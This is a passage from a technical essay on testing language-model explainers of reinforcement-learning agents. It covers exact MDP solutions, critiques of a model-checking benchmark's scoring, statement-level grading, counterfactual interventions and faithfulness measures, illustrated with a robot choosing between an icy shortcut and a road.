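Explainers, like tools, can be tested on a problem with a known answer. If the MDP is fully known, a program can compute the correct answers and check the explainer's replies against them. Gross and Spieker developed this into a testing method in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*.

### From the model to a verdict

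The method has four stages.

1. The model checker Storm solves the MDP. For each state it computes a value V(s), the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the goal. For each action it computes Q(s, a), the probability of reaching the goal if the agent takes that action and then acts optimally. A second run gives the danger D(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever entering an unsafe state.
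2. A program generates possible questions, scores their difficulty and keeps the hardest, up to 20 of each type.
3. It inserts the state and the available actions into a prompt template. The language model has to reply in a fixed format, such as a ranked list of actions.
4. A parser reads the reply, and the program compares it with Storm's result.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on the first stage, from writing an MDP in Python to extracting the best policy.

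Unlike the action values used so far for the junction, these measure only the probability that the robot eventually reaches the goal, ignoring costs, penalties and discounting. ICE has a value of 0.9, while ROAD and WAIT both have a value of 1, because a robot that waits can still take the road. A test based on these values therefore can't grade an answer to "why ROAD, not WAIT?" It would also rank ICE last at a discount factor of 0.7, where ICE has the highest expected return.

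The method also accepts expected rewards, which are much better suited to an agent trained on rewards. Discounting can be included by ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after every step. With γ = 0.9, the robot receives a reward of −1 for setting off down the road and has a 0.9 chance of continuing to the goal, so its expected reward is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, as before.

### Ten types of question

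Some of the questions concern bottlenecks, states that every successful run must pass through, and dead ends, from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. For the junction, with values that count only reaching the goal, the ten types look like this:

| Type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | How likely is the robot to reach the goal from the junction? | 1 |
| Best action | Which action is best at the junction? | ROAD or WAIT |
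| Worst action | Which action is worst? | ICE |
| Full ranking | Rank all three actions. | ROAD and WAIT in either order, then ICE |
| More promising state | Is the robot more likely to succeed on the road or after a fall? | On the road |
| Safer state | Is it safer on the road or after a fall? | On the road |
| Dead ends in a group | Is there a dead end among the junction, the road and the fallen state? | Yes |
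| Bottleneck | Must every successful run use the road? | No, the ice can also lead to the goal |
| Which is the bottleneck | The junction or the road? | The junction |
| Bottleneck in a group | Is there one among the road and the fallen state? | No |

The questions about the best action, the worst action and the full ranking are the most relevant to "why" and "why not". Of these, only the ranking always shows how the chosen action compares with the alternative. A model that correctly names the best of six actions may still rank the other five incorrectly. The simplest test for a contrastive question would be to name two actions and ask the model which is better. Gross and Spieker ask for this kind of comparison between states but not between actions, though their method would allow it.

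Questions about safety and dead ends test the reasons an explanation might give, such as "a fall would have ended the attempt". But a state's danger is calculated assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from there, so the junction has a danger of 0 because the robot can avoid the ice. Grading "the ice is riskier than the road" therefore requires the probability of a fall after each action, which is 0.1 for the ice and 0 for the road. A model checker can compute these probabilities too.

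### How the program picks hard cases

The difficulty score δ depends on the type of question. For the best action it is

δ = 1 − (number of best actions) / (number of available actions)

so a state with one best action out of six scores 0.83, and a state where every action is equally good scores 0. For a full ranking, δ is 1 minus the smallest gap between neighbouring action values. Questions that compare two states are harder when the states have similar values. For the chance of success, the program prefers states where the correct answer is close to 0.5. For bottlenecks, it looks for states that lie on many paths. Most yes-or-no questions are balanced first, so that a model can't do well by always answering "yes".

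To test the selection method, Gross and Spieker compared the selected questions with randomly chosen ones for every combination of model, environment and question type. Scores were lower on the selected questions in 75 of 220 combinations, higher in 61 and equal in 84. The effect is statistically significant (p = 0.035) but small.

The published scores suggest that selecting for difficulty produced harder questions for some types but easier ones for at least one. For the best action, scores on the selected questions were lower in 16 of 28 combinations and higher in 2. For full rankings, they were lower in 4 and higher in 17, probably because of ties. If two actions have equal values, the smallest gap is 0 and the formula gives the highest difficulty, but the grading accepts the two actions in either order. The junction, for example, gets the highest difficulty, although a model only has to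 put ICE last. Anyone reusing the formula should leave out exact ties.

Selecting hard best-action questions also makes guessing less successful. In Transporter, a pickup-and-delivery task, random answers were right in 90% of the randomly chosen states but only 20% of the selected ones, because most actions in the randomly chosen states were equally good. A score on best-action questions is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of random answers to the same questions.

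### Results

Gross and Spieker used seven environments: Frozen Lake, Transporter, a stock market, a job shop with uncertain job durations, a dam with uncertain inflow, and two puzzles (ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and measuring water with jugs). They tested three models with downloadable weights and asked each question once. On the selected questions, Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step, averaged 0.85, Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.70, and the small Gemma 3 1B averaged 0.43, below the 0.51 average for random answers.

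Averaging the published scores over the seven environments gives the following results for four of the types closest to "why not" questions:

| Question type | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Worst action | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Full ranking | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Dead ends in a group | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

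Gross and Spieker report that the hardest types of statement were those about dead ends in a group (0.59), the worst action (0.60) and bottlenecks in a group (0.63). But those averages include the random answers, and Qwen3.5 did well on the worst action. Gemma 3 1B scored exactly 0.50 on dead ends in all seven environments, as a model would if it gave the same answer every time.

Qwen3.5's average also hides large differences between environments. It scored 0.99 and 0.98 on the two puzzles, which appear widely online, but 0.74 on the dam and 0.59 on the job shop. In the job shop it named the best action in 25% of cases, compared with 50% for Gemma 4 31B and 30% for random answers. A developer could not tell from the overall average that an explainer based on Qwen3.5 would do no better than guessing when asked which job to schedule next.

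### Scores that rest on very few questions

For "more promising state" and "safer state", every score in four of the environments is either 0 or 1, even for the random answers. If each score covered just two questions, the chance of all 16 random scores being 0 or 1 would be about 1 in 65,000, so each score very probably rests on a single question. Each of these scores still counts as much towards the average as a score based on 20 questions.

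Without these scores, the averages are 0.83 for Qwen3.5, 0.72 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.47 for random answers. The two larger models keep their ranks, but the reported finding that Gemma 3 1B does worse than random no longer holds. In the three environments with more than one "safer state" question, Qwen3.5 averages only 0.55, which is worrying for an explainer that has to talk about risk.

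Frozen Lake is also too small for 20 best-action questions. Four of its 16 squares are holes and one is the goal, which leaves 11 where the agent has to choose. The published scores are all multiples of 1/11, so the selected and random questions were apparently the same 11. Gross and Spieker had set the models to always choose the most likely next word, but Qwen3.5 still got 6 right in one run and 8 in the other, so asking each question once is not enough.

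### How the program graded probabilities

According to the paper, an answer about the chance of success is correct only if it equals Storm's result, but the scores don't fit this rule. A random number between 0 and 1 would almost never be exactly right, yet random answers scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on the selected questions. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.99 in Transporter, but with 20 answers each marked right or wrong, the highest possible score below 1 is 0.95.

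The program must therefore have given partial credit. One rule that fits well is

score = 1 − |answer − V(s)|

Under this rule, a random answer scores 0.5 on average when the true probability is 0 or 1, and 0.75 when the true probability is 0.5. Random answers scored 0.45 and 0.48 on the two puzzles, where success is either certain or impossible, and 0.75 and 0.73 on the job shop and the dam.

If this is the rule, the scores for this question type are hard to use. No model beat random answers in the job shop, yet a model that always replied "0.5" would have scored close to 1 there, because the selected states tend to have values near 0.5. Some ranking scores, such as 0.98, are also possible only with partial credit, perhaps for each pair of actions in the right order. The average of 0.85 is therefore not the share of questions that Qwen3.5 answered correctly, although the paper's abstract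 presents it as a pass rate.

A number in a language model's answer should count as correct if it is close enough to the exact value. For example, the best possible chance of success from the start of Frozen Lake is about 0.822, and "0.82" is a good answer. A margin of 0.01 seems reasonable, with the average error reported separately. Storm's results also contain small numerical errors, for which *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) allows a margin of 0.0001. Two actions whose values differ by less than Storm's error should count as tied.

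### What the models knew about the environment

A model can answer wrongly because it reasoned badly or because the prompt left out information it needed. The paper's only template, an illustration set in a 5×5 grid, gives the positions of the agent, the exit and a trap, and lists the available actions, but it includes no transition probabilities. If the prompts for the seven environments were similar, they left out how slippery the ice was and how long the jobs took. That omission could explain Qwen3.5's 0.25 in the job shop.

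An earlier Frozen Lake prompt by Gross and colleagues, for language models acting as the agent, includes the positions of the holes and a probability of 0.33 that a move goes in the intended direction. Unless the prompt includes such details, a test of whether the model can work out their consequences partly measures its recall of the standard version of the game.

A model that answers without reasoning first may choose poorly even when it has complete information. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) compared models' moves in Frozen Lake with the exact solution. Jev is a commercial model that selects from given options without writing text. Its prompt included the slip probabilities, but it chose an optimal move only 29.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for random moves. It almost always headed towards the goal, although moving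 along a wall is often safer. Two open-weight models did no better with their step-by-step reasoning turned off. In a follow-up test on 500 fixed positions, Jev's problem largely disappeared only when each option listed the places the move could land and their probabilities.

Models that can reason do far better with the full description. Gross gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the complete PRISM code and a description of Frozen Lake, a stock market or a taxi task, and asked them to write the weights of a small neural network to act as the agent. In all 18 runs, the first network they produced reached the goal with the highest possible probability. These models are stronger and did a different task, so the result doesn't explain Qwen3.5's errors. It does suggest that anyone running such a test should put the whole transition model in the prompt before attributing errors to the explainer.

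The prompt, which people write by hand, must also match the PRISM model. If the prompt gives a slip probability of 0.2 and the PRISM model has 0.33, the program may mark a correct answer as wrong.

### What a pass means

The correct answers in this test describe optimal behaviour, not the behaviour of any particular agent. The robot that makes a needless stop on the road can expect 6.2 from the road and 7 from the ice, but an explainer that wrongly says the road is better for this robot would still pass. Gross and Spieker point out that the same method works for a fixed policy, but they don't test this in their experiments.

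They argue that a model must pass before its explanations can be trusted, since a model that doesn't know which action is better can't properly explain a choice. This holds for explainers that work from a description alone. An explainer that receives computed action values doesn't need to work out the ranking itself, so it could still be trustworthy even if it scores poorly without them. A model that misranks two nearly equal actions may also still rank actions correctly when the difference is large.

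Passing these checks doesn't show that a model can explain an agent's choices, because the models return only a number, a name, a list, or a yes or no. A model could correctly rank ROAD ahead of ICE and still give a wrong explanation, such as that the road is shorter.

Questions used to test an explainer should come mainly from states that the agent visits, or that the alternative action would lead to, since users will ask about those. What happens in other states may matter little. Two of the networks in Gross's taxi task chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but completed both jobs with certainty, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect their success.

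### Breaking a written answer into statements

To grade an explanation in ordinary prose, one can split it into statements and check each one. Suppose an explainer answers "why ROAD, not ICE?" like this:

"The robot took the road because the ice was too risky. One crossing in ten ends in a fall, and that outweighs the drawback of the detour. The road is also the fastest way to the goal. Waiting would have been even safer, but it would have earned less."

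With the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, the statements can be graded as follows:

| Statement | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing in ten ends in a fall. | The probability of a fall after ICE is 0.1. | True |
| The road is the better choice. | 8 is greater than 7. | True |
| The risk outweighs the cost of the detour. | The average loss is 3 on the ice and 2 on the road. | True |
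| The road is the fastest way to the goal. | The road takes two steps, a successful crossing one. | False |
| Waiting is safer than taking the road. | If the robot then takes the road, the probability of a fall is 0 either way. | False |
| Waiting would have earned less. | 6.2 is less than 8. | True |
| The risk is the reason the robot chose the road. | The MDP doesn't show how the robot chose. | Can't be graded |

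Four of the six gradable statements are true. Of the two errors, the one about speed is more serious because it wrongly gives the road an advantage over the ice. The one about waiting concerns an action that nobody asked about.

An explainer can score perfectly on the share of true statements by saying very little, for instance only that the road leads to the goal. The grader therefore also needs a list of points the answer must contain, taken from the reference answer. Here the list would have two points: the road has the higher expected return, and the risk of a fall outweighs the road's cost and delay. The sample answer contains both, except that it gets the delay wrong.

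Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, use both kinds of score for explanations of chess moves. A language model splits each explanation into claims and each claim into smaller statements. GPT-5.4 checks these statements with more than 15 chess tools, which can look up where a piece stands, test whether a move is legal or get an evaluation from a chess engine. It then compares the correct claims with points made by human experts.

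| Model | False statements, no tools | False statements, with tools | Expert points covered, no tools | Expert points covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |

Letting the explainer use the tools reduced false statements for all three models, but none covered more than about 58% of the experts' points. With tools, GPT-5.4 made less than half as many errors but left out just as many of the experts' points. Gemini's coverage fell because it often used up its allowance of tool calls and wrote nothing. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that an explanation gives the reasons that matter.

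The grading also makes mistakes, and it is better at confirming errors than at showing that an explanation has none. Four experienced chess players checked 50 of the claims. Depending on the player, they agreed with 83% to 94% of GPT-5.4's "false" verdicts but only 14% to 57% of its "correct" verdicts. On 29 claims that all four players confidently rejected, GPT-5.4 missed 21% of the errors, and 48% when it had to work without tools.

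Some of these mistakes arise because splitting an explanation can strip a statement of its context. At the junction, "it takes only one step" is true of the ice but false of the road, so each statement has to name the action. Splitting can also remove the link between two facts. "The ice is risky" and "the detour costs 1" are both true, but the explanation depends on which matters more. Hebbar and colleagues therefore have the grader check the original claim together with its parts, including any causal link between them.

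For a small MDP, the language model used in grading only has to translate statements into a form that a program can check. It turns "the ice is riskier" into a comparison of two fall probabilities, and the program calculates both and compares them. A person can then check a sample of the translations, which is easier than checking the calculations. Vague words need to be defined in advance. "Too risky" could mean that the ice has the lower expected return, or that a one-in-ten chance of falling is unacceptable whatever the reward. The program can check only the first meaning against the rewards.

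### Tests of newer models

The three models that Gross and Spieker tested are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. No published study appears to have graded a frontier model's explanations of an agent against an exactly solved MDP. The closest evidence comes from studies of how well frontier models choose actions themselves, and from chess.

In some games with an exact solution, the best models now choose almost perfectly. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new two-player card games, so that no model could have memorized them, and solved 27 of them exactly. Against an opponent playing the optimal strategy, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any available. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that frontier models played optimally in Nim and near-optimally in tic-tac-toe, but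 won no games of Connect Four against a program that searches ahead.

Results are weaker in some practical tasks. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a support agent for phone customers, tended to ask about faults that never occur before the most common one. In a simulated coding task, they also had a language model estimate the probabilities and passed its estimates to a solver. The solver's decisions were as good as with the true probabilities, and better than the model's own choices. The model's estimates were evidently good enough, but it didn't combine them well, which is a good reason to give an explainer computed action values.

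Choosing well and explaining well are also different skills. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tests contrastive explanations by asking models why a chess engine prefers one move to another. It checks whether the ideas in each explanation still hold in continuations of the game that the model hasn't seen. Explanations from eight models, four of them frontier models, often relied on surface features of the position. This test is not exact, because a chess engine only estimates how good a move is.

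A question's wording may matter even for strong models. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models probability problems with known answers. Average accuracy was 0.96 on standard exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones, and a misleading hint in the prompt lowered performance by up to 34%. A user can include such a hint by accident, as in "Why did the robot take the road when the ice was the better choice?", which is based on a false assumption at the original junction. A good explainer should correct that assumption. Such questions are easy to add to an automatic test because the exact solution shows which assumptions are false.

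## Checking whether the answer describes this agent

The explanation "The robot took the road because the risk of a fall outweighed the detour" passes every check against an exact solution of the junction, but it is false of the robot that never steps on ice. Detecting this error requires watching the robot in situations where the stated reason would lead it to act differently.

### Changing the cause

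If the risk outweighed the detour at a fall probability of 0.1, a much smaller risk should not. Suppose an engineer lowers the probability to 0.02. ICE is then worth

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4

and ROAD is still worth 8. A robot that weighs the risk now crosses the ice. The robot that never steps on ice still takes the road, so the explanation is false of it.

The size of the change matters. At a probability of 0.08, ICE is worth 7.6 and both robots take the road, so the test doesn't distinguish them. The test also works only if the robot can observe the change. Changing the rewards has a similar drawback. Most agents use rewards only during training, so a smaller penalty for falling wouldn't change a trained policy, and retraining with the new penalty would produce a different robot.

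A wrong explanation of an agent that plays the video game Pong can look convincing. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can do well by watching that paddle instead of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that trained agents learn this shortcut. Yet a map of what influenced such an agent highlights the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were aiming the ball past its opponent. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that when the opponent was hidden, the agent moved down and missed the ball.

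An agent might miss the ball when the opponent is removed simply because it never saw such a screen in training. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of 50 variations on 16 Atari games, includes a milder change in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball. Agents miss the ball in this version too, which is better evidence that they were following the opponent's paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) favours changes like this one, which make a game no harder for people, because they rule out added difficulty as the reason an agent fails.

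Researchers have often skipped this step. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed papers that used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, only 3 of which came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects matter, what the agent has learned about them and what behaviour should follow.

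They applied this to Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and a saliency map did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel, which undermines the map as evidence for the claim. The agent might still aim at tunnels, since the researchers compared the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball.

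Atrey and colleagues also warn against changes that alter more than intended. Salt on the ice lowers the risk of a fall, but it may also change the colour of the ice. If the robot then crosses, either change could be the reason. Changing the sensor's risk reading but not the colour would separate the two effects.

In larger tasks, a change that affects the decision can be hard to find. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, tested four programs that search for a state in which the agent would act differently. Their agent moved bicycles between five rental stations, and 38 numbers described each state. All four programs found an alternative for 99 of 100 states. The fastest took under a millisecond after hours of training, but 18% of the states it found were impossible, for example because a station held more bicycles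 than it had room for. The other three searched only states the agent could reach, so they produced no impossible ones, but they took 35 to 191 seconds on average. A state found this way can differ from the original in several respects, so the engineer still has to undo the differences one at a time to see which mattered.

### Predicting new choices

An explanation that describes the agent should help someone predict what it will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this idea to test language models that explain their own answers. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a similar question. If the explanation is faithful, seeing it should make the observer's predictions more accurate.

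For the robots, the observer could be a person or a second language model that knows the rewards and transition probabilities. Take four new junctions where the probability of a fall is 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.2. Crossing is the better choice at the first two. An observer who assumes that robots choose well would score as follows:

| Robot | No explanation | "The risk outweighed the detour" | "It never steps on ice" |
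|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the risk | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Never steps on ice | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

For the robot that never steps on ice, only the true explanation improves the observer's predictions. For the robot that weighs the risk, the true explanation improves nothing, because the observer had already assumed it. A gain of zero can therefore mean that an explanation is false or that it is true but already assumed. Comparing it with a rival explanation, as the table does, shows which is the case. The junctions at 0.08 and 0.2 don't help with this comparison because both robots take the road there, so most test states should be ones where the candidate explanations predict different actions.

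Making the agent look sensible doesn't help an explanation do well on the test. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but anyone who knows it can predict when the model will refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

A prediction test can fail to detect false statements in an explanation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants' predictions were not significantly less accurate when an explanation contained false statements. The study was small enough to have missed a modest effect, but an error about something irrelevant to the agent's next move would not affect a prediction of that move. Explanations can also make predictions worse, as some from AXIS did.

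### When the explanation gives away the action

A prediction test doesn't work if the observer has to predict the same action the explanation is about, because the explanation can reveal the action without explaining its cause. This problem is called leakage, and "The robot took the road because it was the best choice" is an example. Asking about new states removes most of it, since knowing that the robot took the road once doesn't tell the observer what it will do when the ice is safer.

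*Translate Policy to Language* handles leakage differently, by hiding the decision from the explainer. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to write explanations from the situation alone. Three other language models then read the situation and the explanation and estimated how likely each possible decision was. The explainer earned a reward for each sentence that made the true decision look more likely:

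reward for sentence k = p(decision | first k sentences) − p(decision | first k − 1 sentences)

Suppose a reader gives ROAD a probability of 0.5 before reading anything. If "the ice is slippery" raises this to 0.7, the sentence scores 0.2. If "so the robot will take the road" then raises it to 1, that sentence scores 0.3. The explainer can't copy a decision that is hidden from it, but it can still guess the decision and state its guess.

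The three models' estimates are noisy, so the researchers trained another network to filter them and used its output in the reward. Their proof that filtering brings the reward closer to human judgement has a gap, because one step treats the distance between noisy and true scores as zero but the next result gives it a positive value. The evidence for the filter therefore comes from the experiments.

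Each explanation was tested by asking GPT-4o to infer the hidden decision from it. The decisions were unit commands in StarCraft II and answers to professional exam questions and maths problems.

| Explainer | StarCraft II | Exam questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filtered reward | 76.4% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| The same, with stated decisions masked | 74.3% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Trained with the unfiltered reward | 64.0% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
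| Trained only to imitate sample explanations | 58.2% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| o3-mini, without this training | 45.5% | 70.7% | 73.9% |

Masking every statement of the decision in the explanation lowered GPT-4o's score by at most 3.6 percentage points, so GPT-4o was not simply copying the answer. But masking removes only explicit statements. In the maths problems, for instance, the working can still make the result obvious.

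The StarCraft II column is the most relevant to reinforcement learning. In the published examples of exam questions, the decision to be inferred is the correct answer, so an explainer can do well by solving the problem without knowing anything about the agent. People tested the explanations only on maths problems. The 45 participants inferred 89.2% of the decisions from the new method's explanations and 63.5% from those of the next best method, but each participant saw just three samples. The main results also omit how often GPT-4o would guess the decision without an explanation.

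These scores show that the explainer learned to predict decisions, but it could do that without finding their causes. If every junction in the test had a fall probability of 0.1, a reader told "the ice is too risky" would predict ROAD every time, and would be right even about the robot that never steps on ice, whatever the risk.

### Turning the explanation into a rule

If the explanation is turned into an executable rule, a program can make the predictions instead of an observer. For example, "the risk outweighed the detour" becomes "take ICE if the probability of a fall is below 1/15, otherwise take ROAD". This also makes vague explanations more precise, because a rule based on "the ice was too risky" must specify the probability of a fall at which the agent avoids the ice.

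*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* does this for the simulated tasks CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and MountainCar, and for tilting mobile phone antennas. The researchers recorded at least 10,000 steps of each agent's behaviour and replaced exact measurements with levels such as "low" and "high". A program grouped similar states and listed the conditions under which the agent took each action. A second program turned this list into rules by finding which conditions the current state met and picking the action the agent took most often under them. If no condition fitted, it used the nearest one.

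With two levels per measurement, the rules matched the agent's action in 74.7% of recorded states, averaged over the tasks. With five levels, they matched it in 80.2%. More levels also reduced contradictions, in which the explanation lists the same condition for different actions. In MountainCar, agreement reached 93.7% after the researchers adjusted the boundaries between levels. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers scored the explanations on the same recordings they had used to produce them.

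High agreement can hide failures in rare but important states. Suppose the risk is below 1/15 at only 5 of 100 junctions. At the other 95, the rule for weighing risk agrees with the robot that never steps on ice. In MountainCar with two levels, the rules matched the agent in 87.9% of states, but their recall, which gives rare actions more weight, was only 62.7%.

The researchers also ran the tasks with the rules in place of the agent. In CartPole, rules that agreed with the agent about three quarters of the time earned only 15 to 20% of the highest reward, because a few wrong moves are enough to drop the pole. But reward is a poor measure of whether an explanation is true of an agent. For the phone antennas, rules that agreed with the agent 80.2% of the time earned an average reward of 0.505, less than the 0.544 earned by rules that agreed 70.4% of the time. The agent itself earned 0.554.

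These explanations came from a template. When the researchers had three language models summarise the data instead, the models left out some of it and made mistakes. To apply the test to a language model's prose, someone first has to translate the prose into a rule. If another language model does this, it may fix a bad explanation without anyone noticing, so the translator shouldn't see the agent's behaviour.

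### Agents with a known cause

The most direct test is to build agents whose reasons are known and see whether the explainer identifies those reasons. For the junction, one could build five robots that all observe the risk. A red flag normally stands beside the ice.

| Robot | Risk 10% | Risk 2% | Risk 1% | Risk 10%, flag removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the risk correctly | ROAD | ICE | ICE | ROAD |
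| Wrong reward: trained with a penalty of 100 for a fall | ROAD | ROAD | ICE | ROAD |
| Shortcut: avoids ice with a flag beside it | ROAD | ROAD | ROAD | ICE |
| Never steps on ice | ROAD | ROAD | ROAD | ROAD |
| Short horizon: trained with a discount factor of 0.7 | ICE | ICE | ICE | ICE |

The robot with the wrong reward stays on the road at a risk of 2% because ICE is worth only 7.8 to it. At that risk it behaves exactly like the robot that never steps on ice, so a single intervention would not have distinguished them.

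At the original junction, four of the five robots take the road. An explainer that receives only the MDP and the action gets the same prompt for all four. If it gives the same reason each time, it can be right about only one of them. Only adding evidence about the particular robot fixes this, however capable the language model is. Including the whole row in the prompt distinguishes the five cases.

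Several studies have trained agents on different rewards and asked people to identify the cause of their behavior. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman. One earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life as fast as possible. For each type of explanation, 100 participants answered four questions about which goal the agent was pursuing.

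| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With saliency maps, participants' most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The reward forecast worked mainly for the agent that tried to lose, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. Saliency maps and descriptions of the next action weren't designed to reveal long-term goals, so their low scores don't show that they are useless for other questions.

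Other researchers have also used Pacman agents with different priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the agents gave different weights to parts of the score. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants saw game images altered in ways that would have made the agent act differently, and the images significantly improved their understanding of the agents' strategies.

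For language-model explainers, the nearest equivalent to a planted-cause test is the search-and-rescue experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They wrote the agents' strategies by hand, so they knew the correct answer for every step. GPT-4 failed to recognise exploration when it was not given the decision path, which is the kind of error a planted-cause test is meant to catch. Nobody seems to have given a language model a trained agent with a planted shortcut or a short horizon and asked it to find the flaw.

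Anyone who tests an explainer by planting a reward should first check that the agent learned to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that remain capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents can learn to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin. An explainer that answers "it wants the coin" would match the planted reward but be wrong about the agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its researchers know of no objective way to determine an agent's intermediate goals, so a planted reward can't settle questions about those.

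### Borrowing a measure from self-explanation research

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) measure how faithfully language models explain their own answers. They insert a word or phrase into a question and record whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the insertion. A faithful explanation mentions the insertion if and only if the insertion changed the answer. The score, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between changes in the answer and mentions of the insertion over many questions.

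To use it on the robot, one changes a single fact about the junction, sees whether the robot's action changes, and asks the explainer about the new situation. Imagine 20 such changes with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the changed fact | Doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Action changed | 5 | 1 |
| Action stayed the same | 3 | 11 |

The correlation is

(5 × 11 − 1 × 3) / √(6 × 14 × 8 × 12) = 0.58

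Cheah and colleagues assign a correlation of zero to an explainer that lists no facts about the junction, and also to one that lists every fact, even though that list would include all six that mattered.

The measure can miss real causes. Raising the risk from 10% to 12% doesn't change a robot's action, even though the robot chose that action because of the risk. The measure can also miss redundant causes. One of the cars described by Beechey and colleagues turns right if it sees either the sign's arrow or the distance of ten miles. Hiding only one of them doesn't change the turn, so neither appears to matter. Testing combinations of changes solves this but requires many more runs.

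Some methods from this field don't work for a separate explainer. When a language model reasons before answering, researchers can insert a mistake into its reasoning and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work here because the robot never reads the explainer's text, so editing that text can't affect what the robot does. Examining the explainer's internal activations would only provide information about the explainer, not the robot.

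Even within a single model, stated reasons can improve without becoming more faithful. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that training raised the agreement between a model's stated reasons and reference labels from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but warns that this doesn't show the reasons reflect the model's internal reasoning. Comparing stated reasons with labels that describe the best reason for acting, rather than this agent's reason, tests only whether the explainer understands the task.

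An agent is easier to test than a language model in one respect, because an engineer can return a simulated robot to exactly the same state and change one number. Inserting a word into a language model's question may also change what the question means.

### What behaviour can and cannot identify

An explainer without access to the agent's network can only guess at the internal process behind its decisions. A robot that compares two action values and a robot with a stored table of the same decisions would behave identically in every test, so watching them couldn't show whether "it calculated that 8 is more than 7" is true. Behaviour can't fully determine an agent's rewards either, because doubling every reward at the junction doubles the action values and leaves the best action unchanged.

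Many explanations describe only the agent's behaviour, not its internal process, so a simulation can test them. For example, it can confirm or refute "It would have crossed if the risk had been 2%". By changing the observations in enough well-chosen ways, an engineer can establish which ones affect the choice and the values at which the choice changes. The explainer can then report "this robot takes the road whenever the risk is above about 7%", which is faithful to the agent as far as anyone has tested it.

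The range of the tests limits the conclusion. A robot might cross the ice whenever the risk is below 1/15, however long the road is. At a travel cost of 1, it makes the same choices as a robot that weighs the risk against the detour. At a cost of 3, ROAD is worth 6 and ICE 7, so the robot that weighs both crosses the ice, while the one with the fixed threshold stays on the road. Until someone varies the cost, the tests can't show whether the robot stayed on the road because "the risk outweighed the detour".

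Passive observation supports even weaker claims about an agent. In ordinary games of Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, so a longer recording wouldn't reveal which one the agent follows. An explainer that has only a log of past behaviour should therefore offer both possibilities.

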